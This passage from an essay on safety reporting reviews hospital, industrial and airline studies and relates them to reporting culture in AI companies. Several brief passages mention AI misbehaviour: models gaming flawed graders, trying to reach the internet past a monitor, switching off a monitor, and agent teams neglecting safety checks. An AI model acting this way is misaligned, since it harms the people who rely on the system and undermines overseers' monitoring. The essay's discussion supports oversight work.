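Reviewers who searched the literature more widely found much the same. Franklin and colleagues systematically reviewed 24 studies of hospital huddles published through 2019, only two of which were controlled. *Feasibility and implementation of a daily safety brief at a children's hospital-in-a-hospital* notes that the results were generally positive, but most studies were uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons. *Huddles and their effectiveness at the frontlines of clinical care*, a scoping review, is more favourable and concludes that huddles improve teamwork and sometimes clinical outcomes. Scoping reviews often don't grade the quality of the studies they cover, so a favourable conclusion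 may partly reflect weak studies.

Cochrane's *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?* covered any method of increasing incident reports, but accepted only studies with designs stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. It found four. One compared hospital staff who had a new reporting system with others who didn't, and reporting rose significantly. The other three tracked reporting over time, before and after a change. One found a significant increase, but only from the ninth month, and two found none. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to guide practice. Seferian and colleagues knew of no earlier randomised trial of a programme to improve hospital incident reporting.

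Studies that measure many outcomes can also find an apparent improvement by chance. If a huddle has no effect and researchers test nine unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have a 37% chance of finding at least one significant change (1 − 0.95^9). Lee and colleagues found improvements in six of nine outcomes, which chance can't plausibly explain, though generous self-grading might. In Franklin and colleagues' review, 11 of the 12 single-unit studies that gave full significance tests reported an improvement in at least one outcome, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a single improvement among many outcomes could be due to chance.

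A new routine may also work partly because it is new. On the English wards, it took almost 20 weeks on average to get huddles running regularly, and one ward needed 86. The first SAFE Loop test could move faster because the units already had huddles, but it ended long before the novelty could wear off. Neither test shows whether a higher rate of reporting would last beyond six months. Huddles themselves can last longer. *Sustaining the commitment to patient safety huddles* studied eight ward teams that had kept huddles going for over two years in a British hospital, and attributes this partly to a strong shared belief in their purpose. But the researchers chose those teams because their huddles had lasted, so the study doesn't show how many other teams gave up.

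Hospitals are also more likely to write about successes. If 40 hospitals held huddles that made no difference to reporting, reports would still rise in about 20 of them by chance, and the managers of those 20 would have something to present at a conference. The other 20 would probably try something else and never publish. A reader who found only the first 20 accounts would think that huddles work almost everywhere. The second SAFE Loop test is therefore more valuable than its size suggests, because its researchers published a fall in reports and their possible explanations for it.

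## What else changes whether people report?

A manager's everyday behavior may also affect whether people report. Two teams could read out the same safety questions every Monday and get very different answers if one manager talks only about the launch date for the rest of the week, while the other often asks what nearly went wrong and thanks whoever found it. If the second team reports more, the Monday questions may have little to do with it.

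Outside hospitals, researchers have more often tried to change how managers behave than tested a meeting on its own. Beckel and colleagues reviewed research from 2001 to 2025 on improving safety culture in factories, building sites, railways, nuclear plants and hospitals. They found many studies of leadership but fewer that tried to get people to raise concerns. The only method their summary lists for that is video messages in which senior leaders express support for speaking up. They found no interventions to encourage a "questioning attitude", the habit of staying alert to odd events and mistaken assumptions. An engineer needs this habit to question why an offline test has downloaded a file.

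Beckel and colleagues also warn that journals are more likely to publish positive results and that many of the studies had no control group. The trials of supervisors' behaviour are among the better studies.

### What supervisors talk about

Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, used repeated short interviews with workers to give their supervisors weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with them. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and kept telling the supervisors that safety was a high priority.

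According to Beckel and colleagues, the share of supervisors' conversations that concerned safety rose from 9% to 58% and was still at that level five months later. The share of workers wearing earplugs rose from 25% to 73%. Injuries fell significantly in these groups and rose in the control group. The supervisors received both feedback and pressure from above, so the trial can't show whether feedback alone would have worked.

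EU-OSHA's *Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen* describes a similar Danish trial by Pete Kines and colleagues (2010). Four construction foremen had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks and received feedback on how much of their talk with workers concerned safety. Three other foremen served as controls. Every week, the researchers walked round the sites and checked at least 100 details, such as guard rails and ladders, against the safety requirements.

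At first, workers recalled discussing safety in only 6% to 16% of their conversations with foremen. Safety talk increased about sevenfold in one of the two coached groups but did not increase significantly in the other. Site safety improved significantly in both, by 7% and 12%, and didn't change significantly in the control groups. The foremen didn't talk any less about production or quality.

Oddly, site safety improved even where the increase in safety talk was unclear. The second group may have been too small to show a real increase, or the coaching may have worked in another way, such as by making foremen check their ladders more carefully. EU-OSHA concludes that better communication "will always improve safety at any given workplace", but a trial with seven foremen can't support such a broad claim.

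Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, ran a stronger test in a metal plant with 364 workers in 26 teams. They used a random number generator to choose 13 supervisors who would receive feedback. One was about to retire and refused, so they swapped that supervisor's team with a randomly chosen control team.

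Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team and asked about their last conversation with their supervisor. The questions covered whether the supervisor seemed to care about their safety and whether the conversation was about speed or working together. Each supervisor in the feedback group then had two private sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, to review the team's average answers and set goals.

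| Measure | Feedback group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in supervisors' messages (1 to 3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 |
| Speed in supervisors' messages (1 to 3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Outside auditors' safety score (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The audit scores are the most convincing result, because the two auditors didn't know which teams had received feedback. The figures for messages about teamwork are less reliable, since some of the published averages are below 1, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

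All of this took at most an hour and a half of each supervisor's time, plus the phone calls, so an AI company could easily copy it. Someone outside the team could ask engineers at random times what they last discussed with their manager, and show the manager only the averages. The manager might be surprised to learn, for example, that seven of the last eight conversations were about benchmark scores.

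The manager could then improve the figures just by ending every chat with "and stay safe". Zohar and Polachek recommend that managers instead link safety to the work being discussed. For example, a manager in an AI team who asks whether tonight's evaluation will finish on time could also ask who has checked its network settings.

None of these three trials counted reports. They measured behaviour that a supervisor can see, such as whether a worker is wearing earplugs. Failure to report is harder to notice, because a supervisor can't see that an engineer closed an open connection and told nobody. Attention from a manager may therefore change visible habits much more than it changes what people volunteer.

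### Making it safer to speak up

O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed 14 studies of attempts to improve psychological safety and speaking up in healthcare teams. Beckel and colleagues describe the review's findings as mixed. Teaching alone often failed to change behaviour, while programmes in which leaders took part looked more promising.

This seems to conflict with the finding that some hospital courses increased incident reports. The reason may be that filing a report depends partly on knowing what to report and how, which a course can teach, while telling a senior colleague in front of others that they are about to make a mistake takes more than knowledge.

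A much larger trial took place in 2021 at Sandoz, then the generic-drug division of Novartis. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) describes a trial in which managers were randomly assigned to three groups. Managers in two of the groups got emails encouraging them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings for six weeks, with a one-page guide attached. One version of the guide had instructions to ask about each person's own needs, such as career plans or work-life balance. The other had instructions to find out what was getting in the way of people's work. Managers in the third group, the control, learned only that the company was studying meeting habits.

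Fernández Castro (2025), in *Managing Culture*, reports the later results, from 544 teams with 4,349 employees. The company measured a team's psychological safety with two survey statements, "I feel safe sharing feedback with colleagues" and "Different perspectives are valued in my team". Scores were already about 83 out of 100. The guide about personal needs raised them by 1.7 points. The guide about obstacles raised them by 0.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

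That is a small effect, but a few emails take almost no effort. Survey points don't convert neatly into reports. If they did, and people became 2% more willing to speak, the imaginary company that acted on 27 out of 100 events would act on about 27.5.

Some teams gained much more. The guide about needs added 4.9 points in the third of teams with the lowest starting scores. Teams with junior managers gained 3.1 points, while those with senior managers hardly changed. The guide about obstacles worked only in the middle third by starting score, where it added 2.9 points. Fernández Castro presents these comparisons as exploratory, but they suggest that a manager whose team barely talks might start with personal conversations before asking what is going wrong.

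A smaller study of healthcare teams by Dietl and colleagues (2023) had a contrasting result. Beckel and colleagues report that communication training helped mainly teams that already had high psychological safety. Tense teams may benefit from private talks with their manager before they can benefit from practising together, but two such different studies can't settle the question.

At Sandoz, neither guide had a significant effect on answers to a separate survey about the whole company, which asked whether employees felt "free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences". An engineer whose manager listens well might therefore mention a failure in the team meeting but still hesitate to report it to the company's safety group. That hesitation would matter most for serious failures, which people outside the team have to hear about.

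The trial measured feelings rather than reports, and it provided little evidence of how long the gains lasted. Sandoz began sharing the findings across the company in January 2022, about two months after the trial ended.

### Compulsory reports and missing managers

Organizations can also make reporting compulsory. Beckel and colleagues describe a study by Nielsen and colleagues (2006) at two industrial plants that began to require reports of minor incidents and near misses, as well as accidents that kept somebody off work. Supervisors regularly told workers about patterns in the reports, and the safety committees used them to plan prevention.

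Only one of the two plants improved, with more reports of minor incidents and near misses and fewer reports of accidents that led to lost working time. Both plants had the same obligation, so it can't have been enough by itself, though Beckel and colleagues take the increase as a sign that an obligation works better than a suggestion. They note that the plant that improved had strongly committed leaders. That could plausibly explain the result, but so could any other difference between the plants.

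An obligation to report might still help an AI team in a way that encouragement can't. An engineer who finds a colleague's mistake can say "I have to log this", which makes the report feel less like an accusation. But an obligation also makes staying silent a breach of the rules. Someone who hesitates at first may then find it harder to report later, because they would also have to explain the delay. Stating in the rule that late reports are welcome would reduce this problem.

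Two American railway programmes also show how much can depend on managers. At Union Pacific, workers watched one another work, noted safe and risky behaviour on a checklist and discussed it without blame. Workers and managers then looked for the causes and fixed them together. Two full-time facilitators came from the union, eight more workers sat on a steering committee, and a manager linked the committee to the company.

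According to Beckel and colleagues, risky behaviour fell by 80%, derailments and incidents by 81%, and trust between workers and managers improved. The programme began after several high-profile safety events, so accidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. The workers also collected the figures on risky behaviour themselves.

A similar programme at an Amtrak site failed to change the safety culture. By design, its steering committee had no supervisors or managers, and employees ended up unsure who was running the programme and whom to tell about safety problems. Committee members took little part, and the programme had no measurable goals. Nobody can tell how much each problem mattered, but the case is one more reason for an AI team's manager to attend the safety meeting.

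A meeting can also backfire when people suspect its purpose. Pousette and Törner (2016) studied six Swedish construction sites, three of which received four hours of training in running structured meetings to prepare the day's work. Safety climate and workers' sense of influence over their jobs both got worse at those three sites and better at the others. Beckel and colleagues report the researchers' suggestion that workers saw the meetings as a way to get more work out of them. Two of the three sites had also recently had layoffs and changes of management, which alone could explain the decline.

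An AI team could easily give the same impression. If the manager asks the safety questions and then spends ten minutes on why the evaluation is late, people will probably remember the discussion of the delay more than the safety questions.

Managers may also be poor judges of whether these efforts work. After a leadership course at a Swedish forestry company, 79% of managers said it had improved safety, compared with 32% of employees. A company that wants to know whether its engineers find it easier to speak up should ask them directly.

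### What software teams add

Software teams resemble AI research teams more closely than railway crews do. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) maps 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026. These studies link psychological safety to better software, higher productivity, more innovation and more satisfied teams. They also describe obstacles that hospital staff would recognize, such as poor communication, problems with leaders and too much work.

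The studies recommend many ways to make teams feel safer, but Manzoor and colleagues found limited evidence that these work or that any improvement lasts. The associations can't show whether they work, because the cause could run in either direction. Teams may write better software because people admit mistakes early, but people may also find it easier to admit mistakes in a team whose software already works well.

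Manzoor and colleagues searched for terms such as "communication", "knowledge sharing" and "software quality", but not for terms specific to incident reports or near misses, so they could have missed a trial that counted reports. Still, a software company that wants to know whether a practice gets engineers to report more will find little help in this literature. Software companies already have the records they need to find out.

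*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and organisations, and that isolated practices can't deliver it. It compares AI development with disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk but the organisation didn't act on it. It also criticises "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as documentation that nobody has shown to improve safety.

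A weekly safety round could become such a ritual. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for unusually critical people. They argue from case histories and don't test these recommendations, so these too are unvalidated for AI companies. They do explain how a routine could succeed in one company and fail in another that uses the same script.

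### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can test ways of organising a team much faster with AI agents than with people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set a goal for catching cases and a limit on average cost, and no program could meet both.

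In each team, a project manager split the work into eight pieces and gave one to each coding agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and small with the two weakest models tested. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

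Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap.

| Change to the team | How it worked | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | All nine agents could post questions and problems | Helped partly with two models |
| Review | Another agent had to approve each piece of work | Didn't reliably help |
| Safety review | Reviewers also had to consider the safety of the whole program | Didn't reliably help |
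| Shared responsibility | Every coding agent was personally responsible for safety | Didn't reliably help |
| Escalation | Coding agents had to take safety concerns to the project manager | Didn't reliably help |
| Safety document | The project manager wrote down safety requirements first | Helped a little with some models |
| Safety lead | One coding agent was in charge of safety and could change any file | Helped clearly with three of five models |
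| Safety lead and document | Both of the above | Reliably matched a single agent |

The escalation rule is the closest of these to compulsory reporting. It may have failed because the agents had little to report. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did. Once Srinivasan and colleagues took these behaviours into account, about 84% of the gap on the sepsis task disappeared. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

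Another AI model labelled the behaviours by reading the transcripts. It had information about how safe each finished program was, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. Archer and colleagues found something similar in their review of hospital reporting, where some staff assumed that reporting was somebody else's job. The agent study suggests naming one person and giving that person the power to fix things, rather than asking everyone to take responsibility.

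This may not work equally well with people. The agents had no careers to protect and no memory of what happened to the last agent that complained. One line of instructions put an agent in charge of safety, but a human safety lead might already have a full-time job or lack the authority to delay a launch. Reviews could work better among people, because a human reviewer doesn't think exactly like the author, while these agents were all copies of one model. The group chat also differed from a safety huddle, since nobody used it to ask each agent in turn what had gone wrong. The researchers tested only Claude models and measured how safe the finished work was, not how many problems the agents reported.

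An AI company could still try the idea in a human team by making one engineer the safety lead, who would check the whole system and could stop any run. The other seven team members might then leave it to the safety lead to notice problems. The Monday round would partly guard against this, because everyone would still have to answer.

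## Does a higher number of reports mean a safer organisation?

Nobody can tell from the number of reports alone whether an organisation is safe. A team files more reports when more goes wrong, but also when its members notice more problems and speak up more readily. English hospitals that file many reports don't have noticeably higher or lower death rates than those that file few. In the early 1990s, major American airlines with more nonfatal accidents tended to have slightly lower death risks. The count is even harder to interpret once a manager or regulator rewards it.

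### One number and two unknowns

The number of reports a team can expect depends on two things that its manager can't see directly:

expected reports = number of reportable events × reporting probability

Suppose a team that trains coding models has 40 reportable events in a quarter, and its members notice and report one in ten. The team then starts a weekly safety round, and the share rises to one in four. The extra reports help the team find a faulty settings template and several graders that models can game. After the team fixes these, the number of events falls to 24 a quarter.

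| Situation | Reportable events | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safety round | 40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| After the round begins | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| After the repairs | 24 | 0.25 | 6 |
| A different team with no safety round | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |

The team improved both times, but a manager who saw only the last column would probably think that it had got worse and then partly recovered, or that people had grown tired of the safety round. The manager might also rate the other team equal to this one in its second quarter, although the other team has two and a half times as many failures.

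The real counts would vary around these averages. If each event independently has a 25% chance of being reported, there is about a one in six chance that the team would file at least as many reports after the repairs as before, even though it had 40% fewer events.

People are also more likely to report some kinds of event than others. Suppose a team reports eight of its ten incidents but only nine of its 90 near misses, 17 reports in all. If the team starts asking about near misses and people report 27, the total rises to 35. Reports would roughly double, even though the number of incidents and the share of them that people report stayed the same. Similarly, near misses made up most of the increase in reports in the first test of the SAFE Loop.

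Dividing the number of reports by a measure of activity, such as training runs, gives a reporting rate that adjusts for how much work a team does, but the choice of measure matters. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) argues against judging airlines by accidents per flight hour, because most fatal accidents happen near take-off or landing. Of the 15 scheduled American domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. A journey from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is therefore about three times as risky as a nonstop flight, though the passenger spends nearly the same time in the air.

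An AI team also has to choose what to divide its report counts by. People usually leave a network connection open while setting up a test, so it makes sense to divide such mistakes by the number of tests. If the team divided them by hours of computing time, ten one-day tests would look ten times as error-prone as one ten-day test, even if the engineers were equally careful each time. For false claims in a model's work summaries, the number of completed tasks would be a better choice. None of these rates measures what share of events people reported.

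### The wards that seemed to make more mistakes

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, joined a study of medication errors in two teaching hospitals. Research on cockpit crews had linked good teamwork to safer flying, and Edmondson expected to find the same link on hospital wards. In *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, an extract from a later book published in Behavioral Scientist, Edmondson recalls finding instead that the better teams appeared to make more errors.

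According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of Edmondson's 1996 paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for drug errors in eight units. They read patients' charts every day, visited the wards and collected confidential reports. The error rate they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

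Edmondson used correlation coefficients to compare error rates with staff ratings. These coefficients run from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (they always rise together). The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with staff ratings of their unit's performance.

Edmondson's explanation was that the better-led units hid fewer of their errors. If so, leadership should correlate more strongly with errors that became known only because somebody reported them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts. Edmondson also tested whether sicker patients explained the pattern, but it became slightly stronger after adjusting for how sick patients were.

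A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, then observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most open unit, the nurse manager thought it essential not to punish people for errors. In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient described being made to feel "on trial".

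These clues are persuasive, but they come from only eight units, so a rough 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.05 to 0.95. The gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could also be due to chance. To support her view, Edmondson later cited a survey question about whether people held mistakes against each other, but in the paper, the correlation between the answers and the error rate was 0.44 and not statistically significant.

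Edmondson wrote that detected errors can't be separated from actual errors in most real workplaces, and that it was speculation to say open units make fewer mistakes. Her study is a good reason not to punish the ward with the most reports, but it doesn't justify assuming that this ward is the safest.

### Careful teams and candid teams

A larger study, *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety* (Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues, 2012), treated willingness to report and concern for safety as separate traits. It surveyed 54 nursing teams, each with a head nurse. According to Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says*, nurses returned their answers in sealed envelopes, and the researchers looked at errors six months later.

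Teams with more psychological safety reported more treatment errors to their head nurses, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer. Priority made a larger difference where psychological safety was high. The highest counts should therefore come from teams whose members feel free to speak but give safety a lower priority.

That is roughly what the multiplication above would predict. Suppose a careless team makes 40 errors and a careful one makes 24. If both report a tenth of them, the head nurses hear of about four and two, which are hard to tell apart. If both report a quarter, they hear of ten and six. When a team hides nearly everything, its count is already close to zero, so being careful hardly changes it.

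Fewer actual errors seem the likelier explanation for the low counts in teams that put safety first, though Leroy and colleagues had no independent count of errors to confirm it. Nurses who care a great deal about following the rules might instead be more embarrassed to admit breaking one. But embarrassment should silence people most in teams where speaking up feels dangerous, and the researchers found the larger difference in counts in teams where it felt safe.

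Head nurses whose actions matched what they said about safety tended to have teams that were more candid about incidents and more careful. If an AI company encouraged its managers to act the same way and their teams improved in both respects, the number of reports could rise, fall or stay the same, depending on whether candour increased reporting by more than care reduced incidents.

Wider research is just as hard to summarise. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies and found a significant relationship between the two in five, though all five findings needed qualification. In one of those five, psychiatric units with more psychological safety restrained patients less often but secluded them more often. Montgomery and colleagues note that a low number of reports could reflect good teamwork or a fear of speaking up.

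### Nearly six million reports from English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has collected incident reports from hospitals since 2003. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5,879,954 of them from 148 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. No patient came to harm in 70.3% of the incidents, and staff judged that 0.9% had caused severe harm or death.

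Trusts filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. Most of the growth must have come from more hospitals joining the system and more staff using it, because care can't have become that much more dangerous.

Howell and colleagues compared hospitals using the 399,751 reports from 2011. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. The researchers had expected hospitals with lower death rates and happier patients to report more, as a sign of a stronger safety culture.

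| Compared with a trust's total reporting rate | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 | No |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | No |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | No |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
| Staff hear what changed because of reports | 0.20 | Yes |
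| Staff say the trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |
| Staff have seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 | No |

The correlation with death rates is very close to zero. With so many trusts, the data rule out a strong relationship in either direction, though a weak one could still exist. The death rate is an imperfect measure of safety, because most people who die in hospital would have died even with faultless care. Howell and colleagues cite research that found only a weak link between this kind of death rate and avoidable deaths.

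Reporting rates were more clearly related to how staff thought their employer treated reports, but the correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how trusts rank. The survey also can't show which came first, since a trust that receives many reports has more chances to give feedback on them.

The last row of the table shows that trusts where more staff had recently seen an incident did not file significantly more reports. If the reporting rate depended mainly on the number of incidents, the relationship would probably be stronger, although a yes-or-no question about the last month is a crude measure of how much goes wrong.

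Howell and colleagues write in their abstract and conclusions that hospitals with more reports had significantly fewer legal claims, but their tables don't support this. The correlation of −0.15 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), and so could the result after they adjusted for staffing and other differences (p = 0.49). The tables do show a significant relationship in the opposite direction for reports of actual harm, with more harm reported by hospital trusts that had more claims per bed. Staff may document injuries more carefully when they expect a lawsuit, or some hospitals may injure more patients and get sued more often.

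Reports of serious events may follow actual danger a little more closely. Trusts with higher death rates filed slightly more reports of deaths, perhaps because a death is hard to overlook.

Who works in a hospital also affects what it reports. Doctors were about three times as likely as other staff to report a death, while pharmacies were the most likely source of incidents that harmed nobody. Pharmacists check prescriptions closely, so they may catch mistakes that others miss. Howell and colleagues point out that pharmacies may also have more near misses. An AI company would have the same difficulty interpreting a difference in reports between its evaluation and infrastructure teams, because evaluators look for bad behaviour as part of their job.

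Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. The advice should apply at least as strongly to AI developers, because they have no shared reporting system and there are far fewer of them to compare. For example, Anthropic found four serious break-ins after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts, while a developer that never searched its own transcripts could announce that it had found none.

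### What the airlines' accidents reveal

Even if staff reported every event, a company would still have to ask whether its minor failures help predict its risk of a disaster.

In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines' rates of nonfatal incidents and accidents with the risk that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. Between January 1990 and March 1996, airlines with higher nonfatal rates tended, if anything, to have a lower risk of passenger death, with correlations of −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents.

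Fatal crashes are so rare that an airline's death risk over a few years is largely a matter of luck, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nonfatal accidents protect passengers. Between 1987 and 1996, passengers died in 15 accidents among 44.7 million domestic flights by the largest established carriers. USAir's risk was about five times that of the others, yet in the previous decade it had been roughly a fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% chance that one airline would do as badly as USAir even if all were equally safe. Any correlation with numbers this unstable will probably be weak.

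By the mid-1980s, major American airlines were reporting twice as many incidents and accidents per flight as in the early 1970s, while their passengers' risk of death had fallen to a third of its earlier level, according to Flight Safety Foundation. Anyone who judged safety by the number of reports would have wrongly concluded that flying had become more dangerous.

Better reporting could explain some of that increase, since airlines may have started to report minor incidents they used to ignore. This explanation is less convincing for accidents, which by definition involve death, serious injury or substantial damage and are hard to conceal. Yet for 1987 to 2006, Barnett found that years with more accidents per departure had, on average, slightly lower death risks (a correlation of −0.18, weak enough to be chance).

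Barnett's explanation is that an accident can also be evidence that a safety system works. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed on an abandoned airstrip without any deaths. An accident count includes the serious failure of fuel management but not the impressive recovery.

AI teams could see the same pattern. A company might install a monitor that blocks models' attempts to reach the internet, and record 50 in the first month. Each attempt is a reason to investigate, but the company is safer than it was when such attempts succeeded unnoticed.

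Minor failures are also useful as warnings only if they share a cause with major ones. Gameable graders may be an example, since Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments suggested that they can lead to much worse behaviour. A company has to work out which other minor failures are useful warnings, because the total number of reports doesn't show this.

Barnett and Wang object to using the number of nonfatal events to measure how safe an airline currently is, but they say that safety professionals must learn what they can from every one.

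### What reviewers find when they check the records

Staff in most hospitals report such a small share of incidents that a slight change in their willingness to report can affect the number of reports more than a real change in safety does. Researchers have measured this share by checking reports against patients' charts or by watching staff at work.

Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues compared staff incident reports with an audit of patient records at two Australian children's hospitals in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*. The audit of 7,785 records found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36, about three in every thousand. If staff had reported another 36 of these errors, the count would have doubled, but more than 99% of the errors would still have gone unreported.

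The audit also counted noticed and reported errors separately. Staff noticed 580 of the 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, or 26%, and reported 25, about 4% of those they had noticed. Raising only one of these rates to 100% would have left most of the errors unreported. The share unreported would have been about 74% if staff had reported everything they noticed, and about 96% if they had noticed everything but reported the same 4%.

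Li and colleagues also had observers watch nurses give 5,137 doses of medicine. The observers saw 2,883 errors, including 144 that harmed a child, and staff reported none of them.

*What are incident reports telling us?*, an earlier comparison by Westbrook, Li and colleagues, also covered two Australian hospitals. It found no relationship between the number of medication incidents staff reported and the actual error rate, according to Macquarie University's *Study medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety*. Two hospitals are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that ranking hospitals by number of reports can mislead.

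The gap extends beyond medication. Macquarie University's *More accurate measures are needed to report patient harm* describes a review of 22,589 medical records in which a standard search for signs of harm found more than ten times as many adverse events as appeared in the hospitals' incident reports. Howell and colleagues cite a British study in which the national reporting system contained only 5% of the errors that had harmed patients.

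American government inspectors have twice checked how much patient harm hospitals capture. In the first check, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), staff had filed no incident report for the vast majority of adverse events. Howell and colleagues give the captured share as 14%. In the newer check, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspectors traced 266 cases of harm at 154 hospitals. The hospitals had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

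That leaves about 35% that hospitals had definitely captured. This higher figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the newer check also counted events that hospitals had found with surveillance systems other than incident reports.

Hospitals often missed these events because they defined harm narrowly. Staff didn't think the event counted, or said recording it wasn't standard practice. Two hospitals with identical care could have very different counts if one used a broader definition.

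Record reviews and searches of AI transcripts also miss some events. When a nurse almost gives the wrong drug but puts it back, nothing appears in the patient's chart.

### When the count becomes a target

According to Howell and colleagues, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, considers their reporting rates when assessing them. The EU's voluntary code for AI developers treats "actively used" reporting channels as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Managers who know this may reasonably want more reports, but some may want fewer because they worry about headlines.

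Suppose a company promises its teams a bonus for halving their reports. A team with 40 events and a reporting probability of 0.25 can earn it by preventing 20 events, which might take months, or by halving the probability, which only requires people to keep quiet more often. The bonus goes to the whole team, so an engineer who reports a mistake costs seven colleagues money.

Research on injuries at work suggests that a bonus for low injury counts would often reward the wrong leaders. *Living up to safety values in healthcare*, a study of 658 nurses, found that nurses whose leaders acted on their stated safety values had fewer and milder injuries, but were also more likely to report the injuries they had. The study didn't test a bonus, and nurses who trust their leaders may differ in other ways. Still, an invented example shows how a bonus could go wrong. If 20 nurses on one ward are hurt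 and 40% report it, the ward has eight reports. A ward where 12 are hurt and 75% report it has nine, so its leader loses the bonus despite having fewer injuries.

Rewarding high counts also encourages trivial and duplicate reports. A team that needs ten reports a month can reach that number by reporting typos in prompts and slow tests, or by splitting one recurring failure into several entries. If a safety group receives 60 reports a month and spends ten minutes screening each, it uses ten hours before it has investigated anything. A report about a model that switched off its monitor might then wait behind reports of typos.

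A company could try to avoid both problems by counting only serious events, but this gives people a reason to understate severity. In the English system, the person who files a report also decides how much harm the incident caused. Honest people can also disagree about how to classify an incident. In the second SAFE Loop test, the share of near misses depended on whether the category included errors that reached a patient but caused no harm.

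Suppose an AI company promises its board that it will halve the number of level 3 events, the most serious kind. A training run then goes six hours without its command monitor, with no apparent harm. Staff could defend classifying this as level 2, and they could defend doing the same with later events like it. After a year, the company could report a large drop in level 3 events without having prevented any incidents.

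Targets work even worse when there are few events, because a single one can change the result. In 1997 the Air Travelers Association gave airlines letter grades based on fatal accidents per departure. Barnett and Wang consider two small airlines with 200,000 flights each, one of which has a single accident that kills one passenger. The airline with no accident gets an A, and the other gets an F. An AI team that reports one serious event in a year could be graded just as harshly for what was mostly bad luck.

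Even a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete count. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked at 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them, but they reported only five. Since the hospitals had already recorded these events, failure to notice them can't explain the gap. Fifteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but government counts of AI incidents could have similar gaps even where companies keep good internal records.

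### Measures that are harder to distort

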